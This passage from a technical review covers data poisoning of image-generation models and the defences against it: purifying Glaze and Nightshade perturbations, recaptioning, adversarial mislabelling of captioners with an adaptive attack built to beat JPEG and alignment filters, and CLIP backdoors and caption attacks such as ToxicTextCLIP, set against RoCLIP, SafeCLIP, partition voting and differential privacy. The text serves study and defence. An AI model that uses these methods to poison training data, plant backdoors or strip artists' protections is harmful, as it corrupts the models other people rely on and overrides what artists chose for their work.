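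Developers could also include a purifier in the optimisation to make the perturbation survive purification. This has worked poorly so far. *IMPRESS* reports that a simple version made it difficult to produce perturbations that were both effective and invisible. Pleimling and colleagues tried it on a tool that protects faces, and only 17% of 17 images resisted removal. A second attempt, on a tool that marks images so that their owners can trace later use, failed completely.

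Neither experiment involved Glaze or Nightshade. *BlurGuard* runs seven purifiers on each protected image and counts only the result in which the protection does worst. This is a sensible standard for future claims, because a mimic can also try all seven.

### Results with newer models

Zhao and colleagues measured how well cleaning restores the ability to edit a picture. They compared the edit of each protected image with the same edit of the clean original, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how closely pixels match. A rise of 3 decibels means the squared error has roughly halved.

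On images protected with AdvPaint, EditorClean raised the PSNR from 13.8 to 19.4. Unprotected images scored 19.6 after going through EditorClean, so almost all of the remaining error came from EditorClean itself, not from leftover perturbation.

They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate particular subjects, such as a certain pet, and checked how often a classifier put its output in the right category:

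| Training pictures | Mist | PhotoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, not cleaned | 35% | 24% |
| Cleaned with JPEG | 48% | 43% |
| Cleaned with EditorClean | 61% | 61% |

The figure for unprotected pictures was 59%, so EditorClean restored training completely by this measure. In a further test, the model was taught a new word for each of three artists' styles. With Mist-treated art, CLIP recognised the right style in under 1% of the results. This rose to 90% after JPEG compression and 99% after EditorClean. These figures may overstate how well the model imitated the styles after cleaning, because Hönig and colleagues considered CLIP unreliable at measuring imitation and used human judges instead.

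Pleimling and colleagues cleaned 19 Van Gogh paintings that had been treated with Mist, then fine-tuned a model on them. CLIP ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for 75% of the pictures the model generated, compared with 1% without cleaning. But it ranked Van Gogh first for only 4%, so the imitations were at best recognisable as close to his style.

Their user study is harder to interpret. It tested whether a model could learn to draw cats from Mist-treated pictures, and people preferred the results after cleaning with GPT-4o even to those from untreated pictures. However, they showed no significant preference between results from untreated pictures and results from uncleaned Mist pictures. If Mist had little effect, the study can't show that cleaning removed it. GPT-4o may just produce attractive pictures of cats. That would be less useful to a mimic who wants a particular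 artist's brushwork, because the model would learn partly from GPT-4o's way of painting.

Some protections fail even when nobody cleans the image. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025), in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to repaint artworks in a different style, both with and without Glaze applied to them first. In 54% of cases, the edit of the Glaze-treated artwork followed the prompt at least as well as the edit of the untreated one, which suggests that Glaze made hardly any difference. With PhotoGuard, the figure was 68% to 78%, depending on the measure.

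They suggest that an editing model treats noisy areas as parts to replace, so a perturbation gives the prompt more influence. Their measure doesn't capture how much of the original survives, and Glaze is meant to disrupt fine-tuning, not editing. Zhao and colleagues report that five newer editors, including Qwen-Image and Gemini Pro, edited protected images about as well as clean ones. However, they had computed those perturbations for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they give only examples, without measurements.

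### Whether cleaning stops Nightshade

These experiments show that a mimic can often copy or edit a cleaned picture, but nobody seems to have tested and published whether a company can clean 300 Nightshade images, train a base model on them and get a model that draws normal dogs. Hönig, Zhao and Pleimling and their colleagues didn't include Nightshade, and LightShed's published figures for Nightshade cover only detection. The closest result is the 2025 work on robust encoders, in which Nightshade had little success at any dose, but that study changed the trainer's encoder and didn't clean the images.

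There are good reasons to expect cleaning to help. Nightshade shifts an encoder's output much as PhotoGuard does, but with much fainter changes than PhotoGuard made in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Nightshade's captions also describe the images accurately, so giving the purifier a caption such as "a dog asleep on a red sofa" as a prompt should help it rebuild the dog. And a base model can learn what dogs look like without the illustrator's exact brushwork, so the trainer can use a stronger setting than a mimic could.

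But cleaning has to be much more thorough to stop Nightshade than to help a mimic. A mimic benefits from any improvement and can pick the best picture from a hundred attempts, whereas the poison left in each Nightshade image adds up across the training data. Suppose cleaning removes half of each image's shift towards a cat, and the effect on the model shrinks in proportion. The 300 images would then count as 150, which is still enough for the attack to work about nine times in ten. Cleaning would have to remove 92% of the shift to reach the equivalent of 25 samples, which still made many dogs look wrong. The effect may not shrink in proportion, however, since a latent much nearer to dogs than to cats might do no harm.

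A refined version of the earlier encoder test can measure how much of the shift remains. The trainer takes her own clean image $x$ and its Nightshade version $x+\delta$, puts both through the purifier $P$, and computes

$$r = \frac{\lVert E(P(x+\delta)) - E(P(x))\rVert}{\lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x)\rVert}$$

Cleaning both copies keeps the ratio from mixing leftover perturbation with changes the purifier makes to any picture. A purifier with random steps should use the same noise for both. Cleaning is unlikely to be enough if $r$ is around 0.5, but a training run would be worth the expense if $r$ is below 0.1.

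### What cleaning costs

Purifiers change the picture, sometimes more than the perturbation did. Zhao and colleagues compared cleaned images with the originals using LPIPS, the measure of visible difference that Glaze and Nightshade use to limit their perturbations. Images cleaned with EditorClean scored between 0.11 and 0.30, above Nightshade's limit of 0.07. The scores may not be exactly comparable, because LPIPS has several versions, but a cleaned Nightshade image could well look less like the original than the poisoned one does. Pleimling and colleagues ran every image through the models at 512 by 512 pixels, so their results don't show how well the method preserves a large, detailed illustration.

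The loss probably depends on the kind of art, though the evidence is thin. Martin and colleagues state, without giving measurements of their own, that flat, evenly coloured pictures are easier to clean because the perturbation stands out, while heavy texture hides it. A trainer should at least check paintings, line drawings and photographs separately.

Computing time rules out the better methods for whole datasets. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, a high-end desktop card, Zhao and colleagues needed about 1 minute per image for EditorClean, 3 minutes for GridPure, which rebuilds a picture in overlapping patches, and 12 minutes for IMPRESS. That gives the following totals in GPU-hours:

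| Images to clean | EditorClean | GridPure | IMPRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 poisoned images in the running example | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| All 100,000 images in that example | 1,700 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| The 19 million MONET images from newer, human-made sources | 317,000 | 950,000 | 3.8 million |
| All 103.8 million images in MONET | 1.7 million | 5.2 million | 20.8 million |

Cleaning all of MONET with EditorClean would take about ten times as many GPU-hours as building it did, or 72 days on 1,000 GPUs. The time would be shorter with faster GPUs and longer with larger images. JPEG compression takes almost no compute by comparison. The retrained encoder that Zhao and colleagues tested alongside EditorClean also adds very little, since the trainer has to encode every image anyway.

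Cleaning every image also means that most of the images damaged are clean ones, because few files contain a perturbation. Zhao and colleagues measured this damage by cleaning unprotected pictures and comparing edits of the cleaned pictures with edits of the originals. The PSNR was 22.2 after JPEG, 19.6 after EditorClean and 16.6 after GridPure. Training may suffer less, since models fine-tuned on unprotected pictures did no worse when EditorClean had processed the pictures first.

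A trainer who wants to clean images therefore needs a good detector to decide which ones. At the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.06%, a detector would wrongly flag up to an estimated 62,000 of MONET's images, and EditorClean would take about 1,000 GPU-hours to clean that many.

### The timing argument

Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in 2021 that perturbations can't protect people's photographs from face recognition in the long run. Hönig and colleagues apply the argument to art. An artist has to choose a perturbation before she posts a picture, and anyone who saves a copy can then wait for a method that defeats it. She can upload a better-protected version later, but this doesn't change the copies that others have saved, including those in web archives.

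Pleimling and colleagues provide some evidence that waiting for newer models makes protections easier to remove. When they cleaned faces protected by UnGANable, a 2023 tool meant to stop manipulation, Stable Diffusion 1.5 restored a recognisable face in 63% of cases and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 in 78%. Neither model was built to remove protections. Hönig and colleagues point out that someone mimicking an artist didn't have to wait at all, because the best methods in their study used techniques older than the protections they defeated.

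The argument is strongest for a mimic who wants one artist's style and has time to wait. It is weaker for a company that is about to train, because a purifier released next year won't help this year's model unless the company retrains it. A saboteur needs the poison to survive only until training, and an artist who wants to make unlicensed scraping expensive gains something even from a delay. The artist's disadvantage grows with the time between posting and training, which can be long when trainers use old datasets.

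### Discarding the image

For a company that finds Nightshade in its data, deleting the flagged images is usually better than cleaning them. In the running example, deleting 300 flagged images loses 0.3% of the data and removes their effect. Cleaning them with EditorClean takes only five GPU-hours, but it leaves an unknown part of the perturbation in each file, and the company would need training runs to find out whether that matters. Neither choice affects poisoned images that the detector missed.

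Deleting a flagged image also keeps it out of training, as the artist asked. Nightshade's developers say that once a trainer can detect Nightshade images, the perturbation works as a "do-not-train" signal. Unlike a robots.txt file, which applies only to a website, the signal stays with a picture when somebody reposts it elsewhere. But the perturbation doesn't identify who applied it, and anyone can run Nightshade on someone else's photograph.

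Cleaning makes more sense when the trainer has permission. An illustrator might license her portfolio to a company but have only the Glazed versions of some older files. The company should ask for the originals first and clean the rest with her consent. It might also clean flagged images when so many are false alarms that deleting them all would remove much of a rare art style, although checking them by hand would do less damage.

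### The law on opt-outs and circumvention

In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use, such as by "machine-readable means" for online content. Article 3 separately allows universities and similar bodies to copy works for scientific research, and rightholders can't opt out of this exception. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations, including with state-of-the-art technology.

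Neither law mentions perturbations. A pattern designed to be hard to notice is a doubtful way to reserve a right expressly, and the trainer can't tell from it whether the rightholder applied it. An artist could argue that a detector makes Nightshade machine-readable, but she would be safer if she also stated her reservation in the file's metadata or on her site. Cleaning the picture doesn't cancel a reservation stated there.

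In the United States, Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. The statute defines circumvention broadly enough to include removing or impairing such a measure. It is less clear whether a perturbation controls access. The statute covers measures that require some information, process or treatment, applied with the owner's authority, before anyone can get to the work. Anyone can open, view and copy a Nightshade image without any of these, so the provision seems a poor fit.

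Section 1201 separately covers measures that protect an owner's rights, such as the right to copy. For these measures, it bans making and supplying circumvention tools, but not circumvention itself. Someone who distributes a Glaze remover might therefore face a greater risk than a trainer who uses one privately. A court would still have to find that Glaze limits the exercise of a right under copyright, and copyright doesn't generally protect a style as such. Even if removing the perturbation is lawful, the trainer needs a legal basis for copying the painting and training on it.

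## Replacing the captions

Each training example pairs an image with a caption. Besides deleting or cleaning images, many trainers now replace the captions. They give each image to a vision-language model, here called the captioner, and train on its description instead of the web page's text.

Trainers replace web captions with generated ones to improve quality, not security. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, describes web captions as mostly alt-text, search-engine keywords and incidental remarks, which tend to be short and contain little about what the picture shows. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, checked the documentation of 13 image models released between 2022 and 2024. Three disclosed nothing about their captions. Among the other ten, the eight released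 from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 onwards all used captioning models. OpenAI and Google used their own, while the other developers used public ones that an attacker can also download.

Developers still replace captions. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for training image models, uses captions from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. In its tests, using five captions per image helped most when images were scarce. Aubin and colleagues used four captioners for MONET because a model trained on one captioner's descriptions performs worse on prompts written in other styles. Florence-2-Large wrote short captions that resemble users' prompts, and InternVL3-8B, ShareGPT4V-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote long ones.

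### One painting, three attacks

Suppose the illustrator's painting of a sleeping dog reaches a trainer in one of three forms:

| Attack | Original caption | New caption | Latent resembles | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | A cat on a sofa | A dog on a sofa | A dog | None |
| Nightshade | A dog on a sofa | A dog on a sofa | A cat | "Dog" moves towards cats |
| Adversarial mislabelling | A dog on a sofa | A cat on a sofa | A dog | "Cat" moves towards dogs |

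Recaptioning stops the dirty-label attack because the caption is the only false part of the example, and the trainer discards it. It should also remove a backdoor trigger hidden in a caption. But some captioning models receive the old caption along with the image. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), which concerns image search, Qwen2-VL gets each picture with its original caption, so a false caption could influence the new one. Mixing old captions back in for variety also brings back some of the poison.

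Recaptioning does little against Nightshade, whose captions are already correct. Shan and colleagues replaced every caption in the training data with one generated by the captioner BLIP. The attack success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points, both for the small model trained from scratch and for SDXL. BLIP's captions often included the poisoned concept or a related one, so the altered pixels stayed paired with the targeted word.

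BLIP dates from 2022, and current captioners are much better. A better captioner probably wouldn't help, though, because it is even more likely to label a picture of a dog "dog". To make the Nightshade image harmless, the captioner would have to make the same mistake as the generator's encoder and write "cat".

Longer captions might make more difference. Shan and colleagues chose captions that focused on the target concept, whereas a modern captioner may write a paragraph about the sofa, the light and the brushwork. The model's association with the word "dog" might then shift less with each training step. Nobody seems to have tested this, and short captions like Florence-2's would restore the focus on the target concept.

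Recaptioning could even help Nightshade in some cases. If the illustrator's alt-text says only "commission for Anna", the model can't learn anything about dogs from the pair until a captioner supplies the word "dog". Recaptioning also discards any copyright notice in the original caption, so a trainer who respects such notices has to look for them before replacing the text.

### Perturbations that mislead the captioner

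The mislabelling attack comes from the University of Chicago group behind Nightshade and works in much the same way, but it targets the captioner's image encoder instead of the generator's. It alters a painting of a dog so that the encoder extracts features like those of a cat picture. The captioner's language model works from those features, so it describes a cat. Wu and colleagues limited the change to 16 of 255 brightness levels per colour value.

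A model that trains on enough of these pairs draws dogs when users ask for cats, so the illustrator's painting of a dog damages the model's concept of a cat. The generator's encoder is a different network and probably still produces a normal latent, so the model can learn her brushwork, but under the wrong word. Combining this attack with Nightshade could be counterproductive, because if both perturbations moved the dog towards a cat, the caption and the latent would match again.

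Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the caption named the false subject, didn't name the real one, and fitted the guide picture better than the original. They tested pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of detailed photographs:

| Captioner | Attack made for this captioner, LAION | Attack made for this captioner, photographs | Attack made without access to it |
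|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% | 73% |
| BLIP-3 | 71% | 93% | 81% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% | 19% |
| Microsoft Azure AI | Not tested | Not tested | 42% |
| Google Vertex AI | Not tested | Not tested | 45% |

They suggest that the attack works better on detailed photographs because many LAION pictures have plain backgrounds, which leave less room to hide changes. If so, flat illustrations would be harder to poison this way. Changing the captioner's instructions, for example to request more detail, made almost no difference.

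A perturbation made for one captioner fooled others less than 1% of the time, so for the last column Wu and colleagues optimised each image against eight CLIP image encoders at once. They suggest that CogVLM was fooled less often because its encoder was trained differently from those eight.

The commercial figures understate the risk, because an attacker can test images on the captioning services first and post only those that fool them. Testing is cheap, since Microsoft charged $0.60 per 1,000 captions and Google $1.50. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on images that had fooled these services, the model failed to draw the target concept 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% of the time with Google's. They reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it saw no security impact.

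### How many mislabelled images the attack needs

In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 image-caption pairs and attacked 25 concepts at once. With CogVLM's captions, the model's failure rate rose with the number of poisoned images per concept:

| Mislabelled images per concept | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
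| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

These counts include only images that had already fooled the captioner. If the attack works on 72% of images, an attacker needs to get about 174 into the dataset to end up with 125 mislabelled ones.

The small dataset also partly explains the low counts. At the highest dose, a quarter of the training pairs were poisoned. Training ran for 5,000 steps of 256 images, so the model went through the data about 100 times. In the Nightshade experiments, dirty-label poison needed about 1,000 samples among 100,000 clean pairs to succeed over 90% of the time. That is about 1% of the data for each concept, the same share as 125 out of 12,500.

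For the company in the running example, 300 mislabelled images would probably do less damage than 300 Nightshade images. Mislabelled images worked slightly better than ordinary dirty-label ones in most tests, but in the earlier experiments 500 dirty-label samples had only weak effects on SDXL.

This attack has a clear advantage over Nightshade because it doesn't depend on the generator's encoder. The same kind of images, made to fool CogVLM, had a success rate of 94% on SDXL and 99% on the transformer-based FLUX. In one training run from scratch on about 500,000 image-caption pairs, with 500 poisoned images per concept, the rate was 97%. But an attacker has to guess the captioner instead of the encoder, and Wu and colleagues didn't test the captioners used for MONET or *i1*.

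### Defences and the adaptive attack

A trainer can process a copy of each picture, caption the copy, and pair the new caption with the original. This avoids the damage that cleaning does to artwork. Wu and colleagues tried three simple treatments and checked whether the filters described earlier could find the mislabelled pairs.

They then designed an adaptive attack, which assumes that the attacker knows the defence. Write $x$ for the painting, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $g$ for the guide picture, $c_g$ for the guide's caption and $\phi$ for the captioner's image encoder. The attacker minimises

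$$\text{Dist}\big(\phi(\text{JPEG}(x+\delta)),\, \phi(g)\big) - \alpha\,\text{sim}(x+\delta,\, c_g)$$

while keeping $\delta$ within the same limit. The first part makes the perturbation work after JPEG compression. The second raises the CLIP alignment score between the altered picture and the false caption, with $\alpha$ setting its weight.

| Defence | Measure | Basic attack | Adaptive attack |
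|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Images still mislabelled | 0% | 89% |
| Blur | Images still mislabelled | 11% | 42% |
| Added noise | Images still mislabelled | 26% | 63% |
| Alignment filter, 5% false positives | Poison removed | 100% | 6% |

JPEG compression and the alignment filter each stop the basic attack completely and take little compute, but they do very little against an attacker who prepares for them. The alignment filter also removed only 13% of the attack made without access to the captioner, although Wu and colleagues hadn't designed that attack to evade it. A filter based on training loss removed 45% of the basic attack, and filters for poor pictures or poor captions removed almost none.

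These tests somewhat favour the attacker. They used only the four concept pairs on which the basic attack worked best, and the adaptive attacker knew exactly which alignment model the trainer used.

DiffPure, the diffusion-based purifier, cut the adaptive attack's mislabelling rate to 1.7%. However, it also altered clean pictures enough that they matched their captions less well. The average alignment score fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and at the usual cut-off of 0.2, the trainer would lose over a quarter of her data. DiffPure also took 26 days to process 50,000 images on one Titan RTX. At that speed, purifying MONET would take about 1.3 million GPU-hours, more than seven times as many as building the dataset took.

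### Comparing captions

Using several captioners helps only if the trainer compares their captions. Wu and colleagues copied a method from Nvidia's image model SANA, in which several captioners describe each picture and a program picks one caption using CLIP scores. Their version used LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. When the program always picked the highest-scoring caption, it picked the adaptive attack's false caption 99% of the time, because the attacker had optimised for that score. When the choice was more random, the rate fell to 38%, though the poisoned model still failed on 60% of prompts.

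The 38% is close to one in three, which suggests that the attack usually fooled only one of the three captioners. If so, a program that looked for disagreement about the main subject would have caught most of these images. Disagreement should also reveal many images from the attack on eight encoders, which fooled BLIP-3 81% of the time but CogVLM only 19%. If both figures refer to the same images, at least three-quarters of those that fooled BLIP-3 did not fool CogVLM.

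Nobody seems to have measured how often captioners disagree about clean pictures. If they named different main subjects for 2% of them, the company would flag about 2,000 clean images while catching its 300 poisoned ones. It could drop all the flagged images or run another captioner on them. MONET's users already have several captions for each image, so they would only need to compare text. Five captions from one captioner, as in *i1*, are a much weaker check because the same perturbation can make all five wrong.

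A trainer with only one captioner can caption a blurred copy of each picture and see whether the subject changes. The adaptive attack survived blurring in only 42% of cases, so this should expose many of the altered images, but it requires captioning everything twice. A different model can also check each caption against the picture. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* uses this kind of check to improve caption quality. Llama 3.2 Vision scores each paragraph from 0 to 10 for accuracy, and Qwen2-VL rewrites those below 5, with up to three attempts. For security, the trainer should set failures aside rather than have them rewritten, since the same captioner may repeat its mistake.

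Comparing the new caption with the image's original text can reveal a mismatch without a second captioner. If an illustrator has written honest alt-text for blind visitors, it will include "dog" when the captioner writes "cat". A program should look for such contradictions, not just for missing words, because text like "commission for Anna" can lack the word "cat" without contradicting it. A saboteur can avoid this check by posting a matching false caption or no caption. None of these comparisons would find a Nightshade image whose captions all correctly describe a dog.

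Wu and colleagues have published the code for their attacks on LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, and plan a version called Hemlock for artists. Someone training a model can adapt the code to their own captioner, alter a few hundred of their images and count how many wrong captions pass their checks.

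## Training methods that limit what a few samples can do

Trainers can reduce the influence of a small group of samples without knowing which samples are poisoned. They can break up suspicious image-caption pairs, split the data among many separate models, cap how much one sample can change the weights, or skip the parts of training where a perturbation has most of its effect. Each method also restricts what the model learns from clean samples.

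### Breaking up image-caption pairs in CLIP

Dataset filters and some image generators rely on CLIP, and a handful of false captions in its training data can change how it classifies one photograph. Two defences are meant to keep CLIP from learning these false image-caption pairs.

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, a method that sometimes trains on an image with a caption other than its own. It keeps a pool of random captions about 2% the size of the dataset. In every third pass through the data, it pairs each image with the pool caption whose vector is closest to the image's. A photograph of a deer falsely captioned "a truck" is then rarely paired with a caption about trucks, while a correctly captioned one is usually paired with another caption about deer. In every pass, RoCLIP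 also randomly crops, recolours or blurs the images and swaps or deletes words in the captions.

In a test on 1 million image-caption pairs, RoCLIP reduced the number of successful attacks on single photographs from 15 of 16 to two, and the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. In a smaller test, it added about 6% to the training time. Much of the protection came from the random changes to images and captions. On 100,000 pairs, these changes alone cut the success rate from 75% to 12.5% for single photographs and from 42% to 0.3% for the backdoor. The model also learned better image features with these changes alone than with the full method, so a trainer could reasonably start with them.

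The same team then developed SafeCLIP. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, describe a procedure that keeps suspicious pairs apart for longer:

1. For five passes, train the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. The deer photograph ends up near other deer, and its false caption near other captions about trucks.
2. Train once on all the pairs at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate, so that matching groups of images and captions begin to line up.
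3. Fit two bell curves to the alignment scores. Put a pair in a "safe" set if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 90%.
4. Train on the safe pairs as pairs, and on all other images and captions separately. After each pass, recalculate the scores and let the safe set grow by 1% of the data.

On 1 million pairs, the safe set started with 11% of the data, and 0.000375% of it was poisoned, compared with 0.05% of the whole dataset. The largest test used CC3M, with about 3 million pairs, whereas the original CLIP trained on 400 million. SafeCLIP took about 30% longer than ordinary training and had about the same average accuracy on ten image-recognition tasks. RoCLIP lost eight to ten percentage points on those tasks, although it trained for only half as many passes, which may explain part of the loss. When 0.5% of the data was poisoned, Yang and colleagues could no longer separate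 most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones after SafeCLIP's first two steps.

#### A later attack on both defences

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) got past both defences by choosing false captions more carefully. If an attacker wants CLIP to mistake a certain photograph for a boat, the caption "a boat moored in a harbour" should work better than "a boat on a kitchen shelf", because harbours also suggest boats. The attack ranks existing captions by how well the setting they describe fits the false subject, then uses a text generator to write more like the best ones. The main test paired 24 photographs with 35 false captions each, for a total of 840 poisoned pairs in a million.

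The first two rows below come from the SafeCLIP paper and the other four from the ToxicTextCLIP paper. For the trigger word and sentence, the figures show how often an image search containing the trigger returned the attacker's chosen subject first.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single photographs, ordinary false captions | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch backdoor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
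| Single photographs, an older caption attack | 63% | 33% | 25% |
| Single photographs, ToxicTextCLIP | 96% | 71% | 64% |
| Trigger word, ToxicTextCLIP | 93% | 48% | 30% |
| Trigger sentence, ToxicTextCLIP | 99% | 91% | 61% |

(Twenty-four photographs can't give exactly 64%, so that figure may be an average or a slip.)

These results may understate the defences, because Yao and colleagues trained for only ten passes with each one, whereas the SafeCLIP paper used 24 for RoCLIP and 48 for SafeCLIP. Even the older attack succeeded a quarter of the time against SafeCLIP, although SafeCLIP's developers had stopped a similar one completely. But the ToxicTextCLIP attack did much better than the older one under the same conditions, so careful wording does help an attacker.

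Replacing the captions before training CLIP would probably stop all of these caption attacks. Neither RoCLIP nor SafeCLIP is likely to stop Nightshade, whose captions are true. CLIP probably still places a Nightshade image of a dog near other images of dogs, so the closest caption in RoCLIP's pool would describe a dog, and SafeCLIP would count the original pair as safe. Li and colleagues mention two related methods, OTCCLIP, which also changes the pairings, and Semantic Shield, which restricts the associations that CLIP can learn.

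### Splitting the data and taking a vote

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP have been tested against attacks, but neither offers a guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a method for classifiers, DPA, which guarantees that a small enough number of poisoned samples can't change a given prediction, whatever the attack.

DPA uses a hash of each training sample to assign it to one of $k$ parts. The trainer trains a separate model on each part, and the $k$ models vote on every prediction. The hash depends only on the sample itself, so adding a poisoned image changes one part and leaves the other $k-1$ models exactly as they were. (Training must also be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model.)

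In the worst case, the affected model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then $m$ added samples can't change the prediction as long as

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2m$$

Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 34 vote for "dog", 10 for "cat" and 6 for other animals, so "dog" leads by 24. Eleven poisoned images could at worst reduce the result to 23 votes against 21, and "dog" would still win. Twelve could produce a tie, and thirteen could make "cat" win. Altering an image already in the dataset counts as two changes, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part. If artists replaced untreated files with Nightshade versions, "dog" would be guaranteed to win against at most five replacements.

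Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three small datasets. The last column gives the number of added or removed training images up to which at least half of the test pictures had a correct and guaranteed prediction:

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
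| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger lead in the vote, but leaves each model less data to learn from. With 250 parts, the individual CIFAR-10 models were right only 35% of the time, so they agreed less often and the guarantee shrank. Even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee covers at most $k/2$ changes.

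In a second version of the method, each model could learn from all the images but only from the labels in its own part of the data. This version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 while keeping 89% accuracy. It works only if the images are trustworthy, so it doesn't apply to Nightshade.

#### Larger datasets

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried DPA on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They also made each model narrower, so that training all of them took less time than training one full-sized model:

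| Parts | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy | Most changes a vote could tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds | 52.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds | 35.9% | 1 |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds | 18.3% | 8 |

The main drawback is lower accuracy. With 16 parts, the classifier lost about two-thirds of its accuracy, and the guarantee covered at most eight poisoned samples.

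Later designs improve the guarantee somewhat. For example, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each sample contribute to several overlapping models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes $n$ clean samples to learn, the number of poisoned samples any defence can tolerate in a dataset of $N$ samples is at most roughly proportional to $N/n$. If the conjecture is true, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few samples as possible.

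DPA can also weaken attacks that are too large for its guarantee to cover. Wang and Feizi put a single black pixel in 3,843 ImageNet pictures as a backdoor trigger. The attack succeeded 81% of the time against one model but only 2% against 16. Each of the 16 parts of the dataset contained only about 240 poisoned images, apparently too few for a model to learn such a faint trigger, even though the poisoned share was the same as in the whole dataset. A large black square in 384 pictures succeeded 98% of the time against one model and 97% against 16.

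Splitting the data therefore helps when it reduces the number of poisoned samples per model below what the attack needs. It should help less when the attack depends on the proportion of poisoned samples. If the company in the running example split its 100,000 images into ten parts, each part would contain about 30 Nightshade images and 10 clean images captioned "dog", so about three quarters of the dog images in each part would still be poisoned.

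#### Why image generators can't vote

Classifiers choose from a fixed list of answers, so their votes can be counted. Fifty image generators given the prompt "a dog on a beach" would produce 50 different pictures, and none would win a majority. Averaging the pictures would produce a blur. Averaging the models' noise predictions at each step would produce a picture, but without DPA's guarantee, because one badly poisoned model could shift the average by any amount.

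A trainer could have a classifier name the main subject of each generator's picture and then show one with the most common subject. At best, this would guarantee the subject according to that classifier, not the style or the number of legs. The trainer would also need to run every generator for each prompt, and each would have trained on only part of the data. If 8 million images were enough to train a usable generator, a dataset of MONET's size could be split into 13 parts, and the guarantee would cover at most six poisoned images even if the vote were unanimous.

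DPA is better suited to the classifiers that trainers use to prepare data or check outputs. For example, the simulated attack on web addresses described earlier needed only 1,000 replaced images to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter reject a chosen picture. Splitting that filter's training data might make such an attack harder, though it would also make the filter somewhat less accurate.

### Differential privacy

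Differential privacy limits how much any one training sample can change the outcome of training. Researchers developed it to protect people whose data a program uses, but the limit applies to poisoned samples too. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one sample. The procedure is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

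$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stricter guarantee. The usual method for training a neural network this way computes the gradient of each sample separately and shortens any gradient above a fixed length. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights. The length limit caps how far one sample can move the model in each step, and the noise makes the remaining effect hard to distinguish from chance.

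For $m$ poisoned samples, the inequality applies once per sample, so the factor becomes $e^{m\varepsilon}$. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that training on clean data produces a model that draws cats when asked for dogs. The table gives the highest chance that the guarantee still allows once someone adds poison:

| Poisoned samples | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
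| 5 | 0.16% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.27% | No limit |
| 50 | 15% | No limit |
| 100 or more | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives a figure above 100%, not that the attack will succeed. To keep the attack's chance of success below 1% with 300 poisoned samples, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.008. Most trainers use a version that adds a small allowance, $\delta$, to the right-hand side of the inequality, and this allowance also grows with the number of poisoned samples.

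Handling every sample's gradient separately takes extra memory or computing time. A stricter guarantee usually requires more noise, which makes the model worse. Quality drops most for rare subjects, because the limit on learning from 20 poisoned pictures also applies to 20 clean pictures of an unusual instrument. Some artists might welcome this limit, because it restricts what a base model can learn from one illustrator's 20 paintings. It would not protect the illustrator from someone who fine-tunes a model on those paintings without differential privacy.

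### Noise levels and image regions in textual inversion

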